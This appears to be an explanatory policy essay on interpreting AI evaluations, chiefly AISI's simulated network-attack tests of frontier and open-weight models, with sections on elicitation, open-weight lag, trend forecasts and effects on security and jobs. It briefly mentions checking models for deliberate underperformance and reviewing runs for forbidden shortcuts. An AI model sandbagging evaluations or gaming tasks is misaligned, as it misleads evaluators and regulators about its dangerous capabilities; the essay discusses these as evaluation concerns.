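In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. The model starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. To reach the database, it must find and exploit flaws, steal passwords and move between computers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack's 32 steps form nine milestones, so testers can measure how far an unsuccessful attempt got. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

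AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. One genuine success would have been enough to show that AI can carry out this attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access.

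AISI's wording is careful because the simulation leaves out much of what protects a real company. Nobody monitors the network, it has no defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty for the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds that the simulation's builders deliberately included a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

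In a simulation that starts afresh each time, a model with a 30% success rate will usually succeed within a few attempts, but a real company's staff may notice the first attempt and close the gap.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The earlier version had finished it in 3 of 10, but ten attempts per version are too few to establish a difference in success rate. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to reliably tell a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

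The newer version is probably better, because it also completed AISI's second simulation, which the earlier version had failed. But a policymaker who only needs to know whether AI can carry out such an attack doesn't have to determine which version is better.

AISI advises organisations to install security updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep full logs. These measures also help against human attackers, so a government that promotes them early loses little even if real networks turn out to be much harder to attack than the simulation. If it waits for a confirmed AI attack on a well-defended company, its advice will come too late for the first victims.

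Restricting access to a model is a bigger step and needs more evidence. AISI plans simulations with monitoring and defences that respond during the attack, which would show whether models can still attack successfully under those conditions. Regulators would also need tests of the safeguards. The joint study's testers switched off the safeguards on the US models, so the scores measure what those models can do without them, not what an ordinary customer could get.

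### "Models cannot do this"

AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April. AISI warned at the time that the failure didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who had concluded in April that AI couldn't carry out this kind of attack would have been wrong by May.

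Elicitation matters so much for this conclusion because a weak set-up can hide an ability. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest short-form cyber tasks on every attempt when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the limit.

Running too few attempts can also hide an ability. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who ran only five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no success.

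An invented example shows how much the quality of a test matters when the result is negative. Suppose that 10% of new models have a dangerous ability and that a test gives a false alarm for 5% of the models without it. If the test detects the ability in a share d of the models that have it, then

chance of the ability after a negative result = 0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.95)

The table applies this to 1,000 models, of which 100 have the ability.

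| | Test that detects 80% | Test that detects 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Negative result, has the ability | 20 | 60 |
| Negative result, lacks the ability | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of the ability after a negative result | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Positive result, has the ability | 80 | 40 |
| Positive result, lacks the ability | 45 | 45 |
| Chance of the ability after a positive result | 64% | 47% |

A negative result from the weaker test lowers the chance by only about a third, from 10% to 6.6%, while a negative result from the better test lowers it by more than three quarters.

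The positive results don't look conclusive either, but testers can investigate them by reading the record of the run and checking whether the model used the skill. Each of AISI's short-form tasks has a defined path to the solution, according to The Decoder, so a reviewer can see when a model took a forbidden shortcut. If this review cuts false alarms from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that a model has the ability is 95% after a positive result on the better test and 90% after one on the weaker test.

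Reviewing a failed run is less useful. It may show what stopped the model, as it did for Cooling Tower, but not what the model would have done without that obstacle. Repeating the test helps only if the second attempt would catch what the first one missed. Two independent negative results from the weaker test would lower the chance to 4.2%, but if both runs share a token limit that is too low, the chance stays close to 6.6%.

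Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability needs to estimate how often the test detects that ability in models that have it. Testers can do this by running the same set-up on models known to have the ability and counting how many the test misses. They also need results from several strong set-ups and a check for deliberate underperformance. AISI published a template in 2024 for making this kind of argument about offensive cyber abilities.

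Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on what extra safeguards cost and how much damage they would prevent. Suppose they cost £1 million and would prevent £30 million of damage if the model has the ability. They are worth buying when the chance of the ability is above one in 30, or 3.3%, so only a negative result from the better test would justify going without them. If the damage were £100 million, the threshold would be 1%, and a negative result from neither test would justify it.

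A developer that offers a model only through its own service can add safeguards or withdraw the model when new evidence appears, but once it publishes the model's parameters, it can't take back the copies others have downloaded. A negative result should therefore have to meet a higher standard before a developer publishes parameters, even if the extra testing delays a harmless model by some weeks.

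### "This group is behind"

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it re-estimated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older rival if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these re-estimates. This generous rule shortens the estimated lag, which would be six months if the open-weight model's central estimate had to be higher than its rival's. The six-month figure fits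 the 8-point gap better, because the leading score has been rising by about 15 points a year and would take a little over six months to rise 8 points.

Even six months may be too short. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The comparison also leaves out closed developers' unreleased models.

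AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. In the simulation The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

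CAISI, the US center, produced another estimate by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a cyber version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models can reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the most recent figure, measuring how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

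| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| CAISI | Suite of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
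| Barry | Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models in general | About 7 months |
| Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is five months behind on one set of tests and eight on another, so a lag depends on the test as well as the model. AISI states that its cyber results can't be used to infer other abilities. Epoch's index covers many abilities, but an average lag of four months could include a lag of two months in one field and a year in another. Neither figure is enough to determine how far behind open-weight models are in biology, for instance, because a developer might have removed biological material from the training data or neglected the subject.

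The lag also depends on which achievement counts as catching up. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and completed The Last Ones once, about 100 days after the announcement of the first model to do so. On average it reached step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On ExploitBench, it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. By these three measures, its lag is about three months, five months and not yet known.

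AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But all these lags are measured against closed models that open-weight models have already matched, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

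Government policy can also change the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the lag might grow to nine months for Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models. The US had tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asia, and American companies had made it harder to train rival models on the outputs of their own.

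Price matters as well as the date. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts could make up for a low success rate, but they wouldn't help if every attempt stalled at the same step.

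Defenders are safer assuming a short lag, because fixing a flaw two months late may allow a break-in, while fixing it two months early does little harm. The same estimate is a weaker argument for restricting open-weight models, because a restriction would also take away their benefits. Hospitals and companies can run these models without sending data to the developer, and some safety research depends on having the parameters. A government considering a restriction would need results from the same tests, with equally good set-ups, on open and closed models in the field it is worried about. It would also need evidence that the open model helps attackers more than the tools they already have. Requiring tests before publication would preserve more of these benefits and leave the decision about a restriction open.

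### "Progress will continue at this rate"

AISI's estimates show how quickly a trend can go out of date. In December 2025, AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed both trends.

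In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, succeeded 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eight hours is 4.9 doublings longer. Models would have reached that length around January 2029 if the task length doubled every eight months, or around September 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. In spring 2026, before either date, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

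This comparison is rough because it uses only six tasks, and AISI has only a few human completion times for them. Sonnet 4.5 also wasn't the strongest cyber model of its time, so the calculation starts from too short a task length. But if the leading model could then handle tasks twice as long, each forecast date would be only one doubling time earlier, and both would still be too late.

Forecasts based on METR's original trend also turned out too low. With a doubling every seven months, the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 would have grown to 3.3 hours a year later. That is below even the lower end of METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. MMLU remained a useful test for less time than its paper predicted, whereas Humanity's Last Exam predicted that models would pass 50% slightly earlier than they did.

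These cases are too few and too varied to yield an average error, and people tend to remember dramatic misses. Most of them underestimated progress, which suggests that the next forecast should give a range of dates much wider than the uncertainty in the fitted line, but doesn't justify adding a fixed correction. AISI had checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This check shows that no single older model determined the slope, but not whether the next models will follow it.

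An extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at a similar pace. Bengio and colleagues consider three courses plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow because developers run short of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Past scores are equally consistent with all three courses, which differ only in future progress.

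The measurement also has to mean the same thing over time. AISI gives every model the same small token limit on its short-form tasks so that results stay comparable over the years. It has also found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, partly because newer models make better use of a large budget. A trend measured with a small fixed limit therefore tracks what models can do with few tokens, and the trend may be different for an attacker who can pay for more.

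A policymaker who knows how long preparations take can often decide when to start without knowing exactly when a threat will arrive. Suppose a health service needs 12 months to replace its oldest computers, and two reasonable trends put a serious threat 9 and 18 months away. If the service waits six months to see which trend holds, it will finish just in time on the slower trend but nine months late on the faster one. If it starts now, it will be three months late at worst. Starting early costs some money if neither trend holds, but the service would have had to replace the computers eventually.

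A law that imposes heavy duties from a fixed date is risky because it binds everyone even if the forecast behind it fails. It is usually better to tie the duty to an observed result, such as the first model to complete an attack on a defended network, and to set a date for reviewing the test. Better forecasts would need data on developers' spending and computing power, new tests on which the best models still score well below the maximum, and predictions that forecasters write down in advance and score afterwards.

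### "Jobs or security will change by this much"

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI describes this dispute in its review of the public evidence about Mythos.

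The sceptics are right that a high score did not translate directly into damage, but a quiet period after a launch doesn't show how large the effect is either. The public version of a model has safeguards, defenders may have fixed flaws in time, and companies sometimes discover a break-in months later. The claim that the two models are equal is also hard to check. Both had almost perfect records on AISI's longest short-form tasks, so those tasks couldn't have shown even a large difference between them.

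Estimating the effect on security requires several quantities that no benchmark measures. Suppose criminals try to break into 1,000 small companies a year, get inside 10% of them, and complete 5% of the attacks they start there. That makes five successful attacks a year. If AI raised the completion rate to 30%, the figure for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and nothing else changed, there would be 30.

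| What else changes | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Defenders use AI to fix flaws, and criminals get inside only 4% of companies | 12 |
| Attacks become cheaper, and criminals make three times as many attempts | 90 |
| Both | 36 |

The benchmark result is the same in every row, but the number of successful attacks ranges from 12 to 90. Even the 30% is doubtful because it comes from a network without defenders.

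Evidence from real systems can replace some of these guesses. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud system. The team found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is better evidence of the models' practical value to defenders than another exam score. But it comes from one organisation, and no comparison team worked without AI, so nobody can calculate how much the models added. A national estimate would need regular data on attempted and successful attacks, how long companies took to notice them, and what the companies lost.

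Estimates of job losses have a similar gap. Suppose a test shows that AI can help accountants do the same work in 20% less time, and that this holds up in real offices. If clients want the same amount of accounting as before, firms need 20% fewer accountants. If lower prices lead clients to ask for 25% more, firms need as many accountants as they have now. The test doesn't measure client demand, so it can't show which outcome is more likely. Even the 20% saving is uncertain, given the laboratory trial with novices and the small rise in software releases.

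Researchers can collect some of the missing evidence. AISI has run a pilot study with the British government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. To estimate AI's effect on employment, researchers also need data on hours, wages, vacancies and prices, and a comparison between firms that adopted AI and similar firms that didn't.

If a government acts on a benchmark forecast too early, it may train thousands of people to leave an occupation that goes on hiring. If it waits until unemployment has clearly risen, many people will already have lost their income, and retraining them will take another year or more. Income support that starts when someone loses a job avoids much of this problem, because spending on it rises automatically with job losses and stays low if they never come. The government can set it up before anyone knows how large the job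 losses will be, but should wait for employment data before retraining half the people in an occupation.
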